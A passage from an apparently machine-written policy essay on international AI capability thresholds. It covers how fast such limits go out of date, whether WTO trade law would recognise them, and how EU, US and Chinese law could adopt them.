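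The philosopher Richard Rudner objected to a strict separation in 1953. He argued that no amount of evidence makes a scientific claim certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. JECFA made this kind of judgement when it chose an extra factor of 5 and assumed that people eat half a kilogram of meat a day. In the invented AI example, using the highest plausible estimates instead of the best ones lowered the limit from 64% to 43%. If scientists made that choice without mentioning it, they would be deciding how much risk is acceptable.

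Political decisions also may not reflect what the public would accept if the committee making them has far more trade and agriculture officials than health officials and industry supplies a sixth of the delegates.

The claim therefore seems right about who should make the final decision, but it overstates how cleanly the work divides. Governments can deal with most of the difficulty by giving the panel written instructions, before it starts, on how large an increase in risk to tolerate, whom the limit should protect and how cautious to be about uncertain estimates. The panel would report the score that follows from these instructions, along with the scores that other instructions would have produced. A government that wanted a stricter limit could then see what its choice implied without hiring its own modellers.

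Instructions cannot cover every choice, because some arise only during the work. For example, the panel might find that its data describe students, while the danger comes from trained technicians. It should then ask the governments to decide how to proceed, or decide itself and say so in its report.

### Limits that go out of date

A Codex standard takes a little over four years on average. In 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic both estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a four-year procedure spans

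48 months ÷ 4 months = 12 doublings, or 2^12 = 4,096 times the original length

If a model could complete one-hour tasks when the procedure began, its successors would complete tasks of 4,096 hours, about two years of full-time work. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, so the table also gives figures for a longer doubling time of seven months.

| Procedure | Duration | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
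|---|---|---|---|
| Technical update | 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Annual review | 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Average Codex standard | 4 years | 4,096 times | about 116 times |
| Usual ISO revision cycle | 5 years | 32,768 times | about 380 times |

The larger figures are unreliable as forecasts, since few trends continue unchanged for five years. The length of the coding tasks a model can complete is also a poor guide to what it can do in a biology laboratory. But even at the slower rate, the models that prompted a limit would be long out of date by the time a Codex-style body adopted it.

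Some standards take much longer than average. New Zealand proposed revising the standard for follow-up formula in 2010, and the committee sent the revised text for final adoption in March 2023, according to Codex Alimentarius. Work on others takes years to begin. GFI reports that the United States and Canada proposed guidelines on foods made from plant-based and other alternative proteins in 2023 and a narrower version in 2024. The committee put off both, and GFI expected another attempt in 2026. ISO's joint committee on AI can start a revision before the usual five years are up, but it works on what its members propose.

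Some parts of a limit go out of date faster than others. The tolerated risk, such as "no more than a 20% increase in the yearly probability of a deadly attack", could stay the same for decades. "A model that can run a whole network attack without human help" describes the same ability in 2026 and 2030. The test questions and the passing score go out of date much sooner, so a four-year procedure may suit the tolerated risk but is far too slow for the test.

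This favours letting a technical group update the test and the score while governments keep control of the tolerated risk. But a technical change can alter the policy. For instance, a more cautious reading of the same estimates lowers the passing score even though the tolerated risk stays the same. Governments would have to fix the level of caution themselves and cap how far the group can move the score in a year. They could also have a short period to object, say 60 days, after which the update would take effect unless a third of them had objected. Poorer members with small staffs might struggle to respond in time.

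A provisional limit can take effect while the evidence is still weak. An AI body could copy the SPS Agreement's rule on provisional measures but set a fixed date for the review. Companies would have to spend money complying with a limit that might soon change. A provisional limit can also last a long time. Europe's provisional ban on five hormones was still in force after five years.

An expiry date makes a limit harder to forget, but its effect depends on what happens if members cannot agree on a new one. If the limit lapses and renewal takes a two-thirds vote, just over a third of the members can abolish it by refusing to renew. If it stays in force until members replace it, the same minority can block the replacement of an obsolete limit. The rules could instead impose a stricter fallback, such as a separate review of every new model until members agree. Members who want looser rules would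 then have a reason to negotiate, but those who want stricter ones might prefer to let the limit expire.

Events can also trigger reviews, instead of a fixed schedule. The body might have to reopen a limit within 30 days if a model scores above 90% on its test, if two laboratories disagree by more than their usual margin, or if someone uses a model in a serious attack. Such a rule spares members reviews when little has changed. It works only if developers and laboratories report what they find, and a developer that expects a stricter limit has little reason to report quickly unless the law requires it.

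## Whether trade law would recognise an AI threshold

Codex limits matter in trade disputes because the SPS Agreement names Codex as its reference body for food safety. No WTO treaty names a body for AI, so an AI threshold would have to qualify under general rules written in the early 1990s. If it qualified, its weight would depend on which treaty applies.

### Why the food safety treaty rarely applies

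The SPS Agreement covers only measures that protect people or animals from additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms in food, drink or feed; protect people from diseases carried by animals, plants or their products; protect animals and plants from pests and diseases; or limit other damage from pests. A limit on AI models that can attack computer networks does none of these things. Even a limit meant to stop someone using AI to make a human virus would probably fall outside the agreement, because a virus that spreads from person to person need not come from food, animals or plants.

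A few AI rules might qualify as sanitary or phytosanitary measures. For example, a government could restrict models that help people design a wheat fungus, in order to protect its crops. In a 2006 case about genetically modified crops, a WTO panel read the definition of these measures broadly enough to include indirect risks. A rule on software that checks carcasses for contamination would be more likely to qualify.

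Most other AI rules would fall under one of two general treaties. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) covers products, and the *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1994) covers services. *International Standards for Regulatory Deference Relating to National Food Control Systems* (Wearne, Hinder and Heilandt, 2024) describes the TBT Agreement's duty to use international standards as looser than the SPS Agreement's. The TBT Agreement also has no equivalent of the SPS Agreement's strict duty to assess risks, which Europe's hormone ban failed to meet.

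### A product or a service

The TBT Agreement applies to technical regulations, mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or related production methods. GATS applies when a supplier in one country serves a customer in another, including over the internet, or when a foreign company serves customers through a local branch. AI can be a product or a service, depending on how the developer delivers it.

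If a Japanese manufacturer sells a hospital robot with a built-in AI model in Brazil, the robot is a product, and a rule that its model must stay below a certain test score lays down a product characteristic. If the manufacturer later updates the model over the internet, a lawyer could call the update a service, but a rule that the robot must still meet the limit would remain a rule about the robot.

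Downloadable weights are harder to classify. If a developer ships them abroad on a hard drive, the drive itself is a good, but a download sends only data across the border. WTO members began a work programme on electronic commerce in 1998 and still have not agreed whether such files are goods or services. Weights are arguably a product because the customer gets a copy to keep, modify and perhaps resell, much like a machine. This argument seems fairly strong to the extent that the customer no longer depends on the developer, but the TBT Agreement belongs to a family of treaties about tangible goods, and WTO judges have not ruled on the argument for AI models.

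Access to a model over the internet is the clearest case of a service. A user in Kenya sends a question to a model on an American server and gets an answer without ever having a copy of the model. In 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body treated online gambling supplied from Antigua to customers in the United States as a service.

| How the model reaches the customer | Likely treaty | Weight of an international threshold |
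|---|---|---|
| Built into a robot | TBT Agreement | Governments must use it as a basis for their rules, with exceptions |
| Downloaded as weights | Disputed | The same, if the weights are a product |
| Used over the internet | GATS | Judges take it into account in some disputes |

Companies sell access to many of their most capable models over the internet, so much of the trade in these models may fall under the treaty that gives standards the least weight.

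WTO committees have become less strict about the distinction between goods and services. In *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, Lachmann (2025) examined the concerns that members raise about each other's digital rules. South Korea once replied that its standard for a wireless internet platform was an interface standard, not a product standard, and belonged under GATS. China argued that complaints about its rules on moving data abroad went beyond the TBT Agreement, and that it had notified the rules only "to show good will". Lachmann found few such objections and none recently, including when China complained about the EU's AI Act. The TBT Committee is therefore a practical place to discuss AI rules, but a government could still argue in a formal dispute that the agreement doesn't cover them.

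Some parts of AI law fit neither category neatly. A compute threshold is based on how much computation a developer used to train a model, and the TBT Agreement covers production methods only if they relate to the product's characteristics. Since more training usually changes what a model can do, the Agreement might cover a compute threshold. A duty to report incidents or protect weights from theft regulates the company's conduct and would be harder to bring under the Agreement.

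### What the TBT Agreement does with standards

Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement requires governments to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for their technical regulations where such standards exist "or their completion is imminent". Governments may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. Under Article 2.5, if a rule accords with an international standard and serves one of the treaty's listed objectives, such as national security or human health or safety, judges presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily unless the other side shows that it does.

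Suppose a recognised body requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 64% on a test of network attacks, the limit in the earlier invented example. A country that adopts 64% for safety reasons gets the presumption. It could still lose a case if it tested only foreign models, because Article 2.1 separately forbids discrimination.

A second country sets its limit at 43%, because it wants even the highest plausible estimate of added risk to stay within a multiplier of 1.2. If another member complains, it has to show that the 64% standard would be effective and appropriate for that objective. It would struggle to do so, because at a score of 64% the highest plausible multiplier in the example is

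1.40 + (64 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) × (2.50 − 1.40) = 1.62

The stricter country is therefore in a fairly good position if it stated its objective clearly beforehand. However, it would not benefit from the presumption, and it would still have to answer a claim that its rule restricted trade more than necessary. The treaty lists available scientific and technical information among the things to consider when judging such a claim.

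A third country sets its limit at 80%, or has none. Exporters have no reason to complain about easier access to its market, and Article 2.4 does not require a government to regulate. Recognition under the TBT Agreement can therefore protect a government that applies an AI threshold, but it does almost nothing to make other governments apply it.

Similar rules apply to testing. Article 5.4 requires governments to base their test procedures on guides and recommendations from international standardising bodies, with exceptions that include national security. Under Article 6.1, they must accept test results from other countries whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the tests give equivalent assurance. An agreed method for testing AI models could therefore have legal value under these articles even without an agreed passing score.

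A government that departs from a standard, or regulates where none exists, must notify other members of the draft regulation if the regulation could significantly affect their trade, and must consider their comments. In an urgent case involving safety or national security, it can skip these steps, but it must notify the others immediately after adopting the regulation and then hear their comments. A regulator that discovers a dangerous ability in a newly released model could therefore act before notifying other members.

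### What GATS does with standards

The *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS) does not require governments to use international standards and creates no presumption in favour of those that do. Article VI:5 applies only in sectors where a government has made specific commitments to open its market. Until members adopt fuller rules for those sectors, the government may not apply licences or technical standards that undermine its commitments if they fail certain criteria and other members could not reasonably have expected them when it made the commitments. The criteria include being objective, transparent and no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service.

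Judges assessing whether a government has complied must take account of the international standards that government applies. A footnote limits this to standards from organisations open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members.

Suppose a country promised in 1994 to let foreign companies supply data-processing services freely, and that the promise covers AI. It now requires a licence for any model that scores above 64%. A complainant could plausibly argue that nobody expected such a rule in 1994. The government could reply that the rule is objective and follows an international threshold, which would help it on the first part of the test. The quality criterion fits poorly, though, because a safety limit mainly protects people other than the customer.

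An outright ban could be harder to defend. In the gambling case, the judges treated a ban on online supply as a quota of zero, which broke an American promise of market access. A government that breaks such a promise can still rely on the general exceptions, which allow measures necessary to protect public order or human life and health. An AI threshold would have no formal status under these exceptions, but the scientific assessment behind it could help show that the ban was necessary.

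### What makes a standard international

The TBT Agreement defines a standard as a non-mandatory document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or production methods "for common and repeated use". It defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, but does not name any. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) explains that governments have a duty to use international standards but some freedom to choose which ones and how, and that this has caused tension in committees, negotiations and disputes. If two AI bodies issued different limits, each government might claim to follow the right one.

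In 2000 the TBT Committee, on which every WTO member sits, agreed six principles for developing international standards:

| Principle | What it would mean for an AI threshold |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Interested parties can see drafts and comment in time |
| Openness | Relevant bodies from every WTO member can join and take part at each stage |
| Impartiality and consensus | The procedure favours no country or company and tries to reconcile objections |
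| Relevance and effectiveness | The threshold meets a real regulatory need and keeps up with the technology |
| Coherence | The body avoids duplicating or contradicting other international standards |
| Development dimension | Poorer countries get practical help to participate |

Weiss (2016) argues that under the decision, the process matters, not the name of the organisation. His article appeared on the website of ASTM, an American standards organisation. ASTM has an interest in this reading because it gives its standards a better chance of recognition alongside those of traditional international bodies such as ISO.

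Three disputes show how judges have applied these rules. In *EC – Sardines* (2002), Peru challenged a European regulation that allowed only one species, found mainly in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". A Codex standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Maidana-Eletti explains in *International Food Standards and WTO Law* that the Appellate Body required a "very strong and very close relationship" between a regulation and a standard used as its basis. At a minimum, the two must not contradict each other. Europe's regulation contradicted the Codex standard, so Europe lost the case.

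In that ruling, the judges also held that Article 2.4 applies to regulations already in force, so a new international threshold could require governments to reconsider existing AI rules. They rejected Europe's argument that a standard counts only if the body adopted it by consensus. A threshold that passed by two votes, like the one for ractopamine, could therefore qualify, although opponents could cite the committee's principle of consensus against it.

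In *US – Tuna II* (2012), Mexico wanted the United States to base its "dolphin-safe" label for tuna on a standard from a regional agreement on protecting dolphins. Countries could join that agreement only if the existing parties agreed to invite them. The Appellate Body ruled that the organisation was not open enough, so its standard was not international. It treated the committee's decision of 2000 as an agreement among members about how to interpret the treaty, and looked for openness at every stage of drafting. Mexico lost this point, but the Appellate Body also found that the label discriminated against its tuna.

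The third dispute concerned Australia's law on plain tobacco packaging. Australia argued that the law followed guidelines adopted under a WHO convention on tobacco control and so deserved the presumption in Article 2.5. In 2018 the panel decided that the guidelines were not an international standard for plain packaging. The guidelines listed plain packaging among the measures governments should consider and left much of the detail open. Australia still won, because the complainants failed to show that the law restricted trade more than necessary. Although the guidelines were not a standard, the panel used them as additional factual support for Australia's position in the part of the case about trademarks.

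### Three kinds of AI body

A body run by developers would probably fail the test of openness, because most WTO members have no frontier developer and would be excluded if only frontier developers could join. The body could open its committees to regulators and experts from every country, as some private standards organisations do, but it would also have to show that the companies did not control the result. A recognised body might still use its technical documents by adopting them through its own procedure.

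A group of government AI safety institutes has more official standing but faces the membership problem from the tuna case. If a new institute can join only when the existing members agree, the group's threshold is unlikely to count as international, however good its science. The group could fix this by letting the relevant body of any WTO member join by giving notice. Requiring each applicant to run a testing laboratory would be risky, since the tuna ruling leaves little room for conditions that keep WTO members out.

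Openness at every stage would also affect the earlier suggestion that states with laboratories write the test and a wider membership decide how much risk to tolerate. This arrangement could still work if every member had the right to join the technical group, even if few had the staff to do so.

A universal UN body would easily meet the openness requirement, but its texts could be too vague, as in the tobacco case, because countries that disagree tend to compromise on wording. A resolution asking governments to "consider limits on dangerous cyber capabilities" would give a regulator no presumption. A document that specified the test, the conditions, the scoring rule and the safeguards required above a certain score would be much more likely to provide one.

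Any of these bodies could also lose the benefit of a threshold by letting it go out of date. If new models could too easily pass or cheat on the 64% test, a government could argue that the standard had become ineffective and set its own.

### Security and the missing appeals court

Governments often defend AI rules on national security grounds. GATS lets a member take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. The WTO's main treaty on goods has a similar exception. In 2019 a WTO panel held that panels can review whether such an emergency exists, but in 2022 the United States rejected panel rulings against it that took this approach.

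It is less clear how that exception applies to the TBT Agreement. According to Lachmann, India once argued that its rules on telecommunications equipment fell outside the treaty because they served national security. The United States replied that the treaty covers such rules, because it lists national security as a legitimate objective, and that they must therefore not restrict trade more than necessary. The American argument fits the text better. In practice, Lachmann finds, security has become a "quasi-exception" in disputes over digital rules, and governments that invoke it are less willing to discuss their rules. A country could therefore exclude a foreign model that met every international threshold on the grounds that it did not trust the developer's government.

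Enforcement is weak as well. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, when it had too few members left, and its last member's term ended in 2020. A government that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which leaves the case undecided. Some WTO members, including the EU and China but not the United States, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. A dispute between the EU and China over an AI threshold could therefore get a final ruling, while one involving the United States might remain unresolved.

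Litigation over technical regulations was uncommon even before that. Lachmann counts 57 disputes involving the TBT Agreement, 11 of which produced findings under it. Recognition would mostly help governments defend their rules in committees and negotiations, and perhaps in their own courts.

### AI rules in WTO committees

WTO members can question each other's draft rules in the TBT Committee without starting a formal dispute. Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital rules raised there by summer 2025, more than half since 2020. The United States had raised 25, China 21 and the EU 18, some jointly with other members. China had defended its rules in 19 cases, the EU in 16 and the United States in three. Smaller developing countries had hardly taken part, so the early arguments about AI standards reflect the interests of a few large economies.

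China initially raised eight points about the EU's proposed AI Act under this procedure, including that its definition of AI was too broad. The EU answered that its definition overlapped with one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The final Act kept a broad definition, and China later dropped that point. Lachmann concludes that the EU explained its rules to others but did not take much input from them. The OECD definition helped the EU defend its position, even though not every WTO member can join the OECD.

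Some discussions have gone on much longer. By November 2025, members had raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times, mostly repeating earlier statements. Repeating a concern can keep pressure on a government, but it would be a poor way to settle a dispute over a threshold that is out of date within a year.

The committee has also discussed AI in general terms. The WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025) describes preparations for a November session on critical and emerging technologies. Business and Maritime West Africa reports that this was one of eight thematic sessions that year. These sessions let regulators compare approaches but don't produce binding rules.

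In 2026, two disputes close to AI concerned a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions transparency at goods council meeting* lists the proposal among new concerns in the council for trade in goods. According to Third World Network, China also objected in the council for services because the proposal would let the EU act on "non-technical risks" in 18 sectors. China's complaint suggests that a capability threshold cannot resolve a dispute when a government objects to the supplier's home country, because the threshold tests only the product.

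In May 2026 the European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) called for a WTO working group on AI. It also asked the European Commission to use international standards and TBT rules to keep regulatory differences from becoming unjustified barriers, while preserving the EU's own framework. These aims could conflict if an international body adopted a looser threshold than the EU's.

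### What digital trade agreements add

Groups of countries can go further than the WTO in their own agreements. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) found five agreements with provisions specifically about AI: four digital economy agreements and one free trade agreement. Most encourage the parties to cooperate on frameworks for safe and trustworthy AI. The agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore is more detailed, covering technical standards, transparency in algorithms and opportunities for joint testing.

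Such cooperation could help two countries accept each other's tests. But a promise to cooperate on standards is much weaker than a duty to use them, and an exporter could not rely on it to get a model approved. A stronger clause would specify the test method, require each side to accept results from accredited laboratories and set out what happens when two laboratories disagree.

Some trade agreements could get in the way of testing. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally bars governments from demanding a company's source code or algorithms as a condition of market access, although regulators may demand them for a specific investigation or examination. Companies might argue that this ban covers routine access to a model's weights. Governments could reply that weights are not source code, or that a safety test is an examination. The European Parliament wants digital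 trade agreements to preserve the technical access that regulators need to enforce the AI Act. An agreement that relies on an AI threshold should settle this question in its text, because regulators need to examine a model to tell whether it has crossed the threshold.

### Amend, decide or start again

Governments that want a firmer status for an AI body have several ways to provide it.

| Route | What it could do | Who has to agree | Main weakness |
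|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the TBT Agreement | Name an AI body, as the SPS Agreement names Codex | At least two-thirds of members have to accept it | Very slow, and leaves out services |
| Decision of the TBT Committee | Confirm that a body's standards meet the six principles | All members, by consensus | One member can block it, and it cannot rewrite the treaty |
| Extra commitments under GATS | Promise to recognise a threshold for AI services | Each government that wants to make the promise | Other governments have made no promise |
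| New convention | Create a reference body and its own way to settle disputes | The countries that join | Other countries keep their WTO rights |

Amending the TBT Agreement to name a body that sets AI thresholds would give the clearest result, but it could take years. The TBT Committee reviews the agreement every three years and can propose changes. However, WTO members adopted an amendment to the organization's intellectual property treaty in 2005, and it took effect only in 2017. If an AI amendment took as long, the body it named might no longer be the right one.

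A committee decision is more realistic, and the tuna case shows that such a decision can influence judges. But the 2000 decision set general principles, and members would find it harder to agree on one named body because each would know which countries and companies that body favoured. Even if members did agree, their decision would not affect models that people use over the internet.

For those models, governments could follow the telecommunications example. In the late 1990s, many of them added a common "reference paper" on regulation to their GATS commitments. They could use a similar paper for AI to state that a licensing rule based on a recognised threshold does not breach those commitments. The paper would not need every member's support, and it could cover the largest markets if their governments agreed.

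A new convention offers the most freedom. Its parties could choose their own reference body, cover products and services together, and agree not to challenge rules based on the threshold. But they could not remove the rights of countries that stayed out. If the parties banned a model from one of those countries, that country could still complain at the WTO, where judges would ask whether the convention's threshold counted as an international standard.

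To prepare for that question, the drafters should open the body to every WTO member and make its limits specific enough to apply. The TBT Agreement defines a standard as a document with which compliance is not mandatory, so if the convention made its threshold binding, a complainant could argue that the threshold was not a standard. It would be safer for the body to publish the threshold as a voluntary standard and for a separate article of the convention to oblige the parties to apply it.

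## Using an international threshold in national law

Even with a convention in force, each government has to incorporate an international AI threshold into its own law. The wording it chooses determines what happens when the international body changes the figure. Suppose a country applies a limit of 64% on a test of network attacks. Two years later, the body lowers the limit to 58% because attackers have learned to get more out of the same models. A company in that country is selling a model that scores 61%, which is within the old limit but above the new one.

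### Five ways to refer to a limit

Legislators can copy the limit into a statute or regulation. The 61% model then stays legal without extra safeguards until they amend the text.

They can also refer to a fixed edition of the international document, which saves reprinting it. When an American federal agency incorporates a standard by reference, its rule covers only the edition it names, and a later edition applies only once the agency changes the rule. Agencies don't always make that change, and some American workplace safety rules still cite standards from the 1960s.

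A law that refers to the current edition of an international document changes whenever the document does. Lawyers call this an ambulatory reference. Since 2015, British ministers have been able to write shipping regulations that follow certain international rules as they change. In the example, the 61% model would need safeguards as soon as the new edition took effect, although nobody in the country had voted on it.

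Under a presumption of conformity, the law sets only a general duty, such as keeping the risk of serious cyberattacks acceptably low. A company that meets the standard counts as complying unless someone shows otherwise. Companies may use another method, but they must then show that it works.

Legislators can also tell the regulator to treat the limit as evidence and to decide each case itself.

| Method | Who controls later changes | The 61% model after the change | What a court can review |
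|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | National legislature or regulator | Legal until they amend the rule | Whether the regulator had the power to make the rule and good reasons for it |
| Fixed edition | National legislature or regulator | Legal until they amend the rule | The same, and whether the public could get the document |
| Current edition | The international body | Needs safeguards at once | Whether the legislature could hand over this power |
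| Presumption | Whoever recognises new editions | Loses the presumption once the new edition replaces the old one | Whether the company met the standard, and whether other evidence outweighs that |
| Evidence | The regulator, case by case | The regulator must consider 58% but may keep 64% | Whether the regulator considered the limit and explained its decision |

Courts usually examine a regulator's reasons more closely than a parliament's, so a developer has a better chance of challenging a limit in a regulation than one in a statute. It has the least chance when national law applies whichever edition of the international threshold is current, because national courts generally cannot overturn a decision of an international organisation. A developer that believes the 58% limit rests on a faulty test might then find no court able to hear the argument.

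Countries that choose different methods will also end up with different thresholds. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) counts the use of the same standards in several countries' regulation as a form of "regulatory interoperability", which is meant to make trade easier and stop companies shopping for lenient regulators. But if one country refers to the 2027 edition of a standard and its neighbour to whichever edition is current, the first will soon be enforcing 64% and the second 58%.

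Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want laws to define acceptable AI behaviour and technical standards to specify how companies demonstrate it. Under this division, a test method belongs in a technical standard, but a threshold is harder to place because it settles part of what is acceptable, which is the law's role. Legislators could copy the tolerated risk into the statute, since it goes out of date much more slowly than the test, and refer to the current edition of the standard for the test and the passing score. The regulator would need the power to reject an update before it takes effect.

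### Harmonised standards and their delay

The EU uses the presumption of conformity for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms a safety component of a medical device. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, known as a harmonised standard. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard are then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A new edition has no such effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it, so the Commission controls which updates take legal effect.

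Courts also have some control over harmonised standards. In 2016, in a dispute over crushed rock used in an Irish building, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, so the court can interpret it.

In 2023 the Commission requested the AI standards by April 2025, but the standards organisations missed the deadline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, includes the late standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities among its reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment (16 months later than planned) and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (a year later).

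As a fallback, the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards organisations fail to deliver, but the regulation lists these as late too. A law that depends on an international AI threshold could stall in the same way, so legislators should include an interim limit that applies from a fixed date whether or not the international body has finished.

But a standard can be useful beyond the law it was written for. Under the same regulation, makers of machines with high-risk AI can rely on the AI Act's standards to satisfy the machinery law until that law has its own AI standards. An international limit included in one harmonised standard could spread to other products this way.

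### What the Code of Practice does

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards yet, and none are expected before August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. In the meantime, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

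Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the EU AI Act let developers rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard appears, but give a presumption of conformity only to those who comply with a European harmonised standard (AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024, an unofficial copy of the original law). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) incorrectly states that companies following the Code gain this "presumption of conformity".

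The Act's preamble makes the same distinction. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission*, the presumption of conformity applies only after a harmonised standard is published and the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, finds it suitable. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge also read the Code correctly. Recital 41 of the EU's 2026 regulation settled the question by stating that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

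A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate for this purpose. A developer that does not sign must show other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission assesses. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that imposes no obligations of its own, and promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than they would have with other methods.

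The difference from a presumption would matter most in a dispute. If a company met a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to presume that the company complied and produce evidence to show otherwise. If a company follows the Code, the Commission can weigh that along with everything else it knows.

Articles 53 and 55 of the Act still refer to an "approved" code, although the 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to approve one formally and give it general validity throughout the EU. According to the regulation's preamble, developers can rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate. The preamble cites Article 54(2) for this, but that provision concerns developers' representatives in the EU, and the intended reference is presumably Article 55(2).

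The Code also lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. They must define in advance measurable tiers based on model capabilities, but they choose where to set them. One signatory could require extra safeguards at a score of 64% on a cyberattack test and another at 80%, and both could be following the Code. AI Frontiers argues that limits set by regulators would be more consistent, but accepts that they are hard to define for every risk while AI risk management is so new.

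### Where an international limit could enter EU law

The test method is probably the easiest part of an international threshold to use in national law. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". An internationally agreed test would fit that description, so the EU would not have to amend the Act.

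The Commission can also change the compute threshold in Article 51 and add benchmarks through a delegated act. Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, has three months to object and can extend that by another three. A delegated act could use an international capability threshold, but the threshold would only determine which models have extra duties, not what a developer must do about a dangerous one.

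The Code is the more obvious place for an international limit. Article 56 requires the AI Office to take account of "international approaches" when it facilitates a code. A revised version could replace each company's own acceptance criteria with the international limit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories, who may withdraw at any time, to sign any update. A company that disliked the limit could refuse to sign and instead defend its own criteria.

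The Commission's stronger option is to adopt common rules for carrying out the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which could include the international limit. It may do this if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, subject to a vote by a committee of member states. The Commission would first have to explain why a Code it had called adequate no longer was, perhaps because signatories had set very different limits for the same danger.

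A harmonised standard containing the limit would have the clearest legal effect, but the record on high-risk systems suggests it would be late. It therefore seems best to start with the test, put the limit in the next version of the Code, and make it a harmonised standard once laboratories get consistent results.

### American and Chinese law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets each developer decide what level of ability is dangerous but makes that decision partly enforceable. It places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they incorporate national and international standards. The law describes catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths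 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no acceptable probability for such an incident.

In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework included an international limit, the state could fine the developer for ignoring that limit. But the developer could also change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

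New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, started as a stricter bill that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature later amended it to follow California's approach, under which large developers write their own frameworks.

Congress has passed no comparable national law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

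Two existing federal mechanisms could still help put an international threshold into practice. Under a 1995 law, agencies must use standards from consensus bodies where practical instead of writing their own. The government can also set conditions on what it buys. Wasi and colleagues point to the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components, which an executive order and government purchasing made a practical requirement for suppliers. An agency could similarly refuse to buy any model above the international threshold that lacked the required safeguards.

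China has gone further than the others in putting numbers into a standard, though for a different kind of risk. In 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee published requirements for generative AI services offered to the public. Testers must draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but the authorities use such requirements when they review services before launch.

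Those pass marks mostly concern banned or harmful content, including political content, rather than whether a model can run a cyberattack, but they show that a government can make a numerical test score part of its approval process. On a 1,000-question test, a score of around 90% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

| Law | Which models or services it covers | Who sets the limit on dangerous abilities | Role of international standards |
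|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | The developer, supervised by the Commission | Codes of practice take account of "international approaches" |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations | The developer, in a published framework | The framework explains how the developer incorporates them |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | The developer, in a published framework | Much the same as California |
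| US federal law | No statute for frontier models | The developer | Agencies should use consensus standards where practical |
| China's generative AI standard | Services offered to the public | The standard sets pass marks for content only | National law encourages adopting those that suit China |

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, lists further Chinese rules on human-like chatbots, AI agents and the labelling of AI content. It defines frontier AI by capability rather than by a fixed compute threshold.

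Its survey of 24 countries, based on public information, suggests that writing a limit into law may be easier than applying it. About two-thirds of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only about a fifth had them for controlling how companies deploy models. Many governments that adopted an international threshold would therefore have to rely on tests done by others.

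### Accepting tests done abroad

In 1981, the OECD adopted a system for chemical testing called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a pesticide or industrial chemical under the agreed conditions, regulators in the other member countries must accept the data when they assess that substance.

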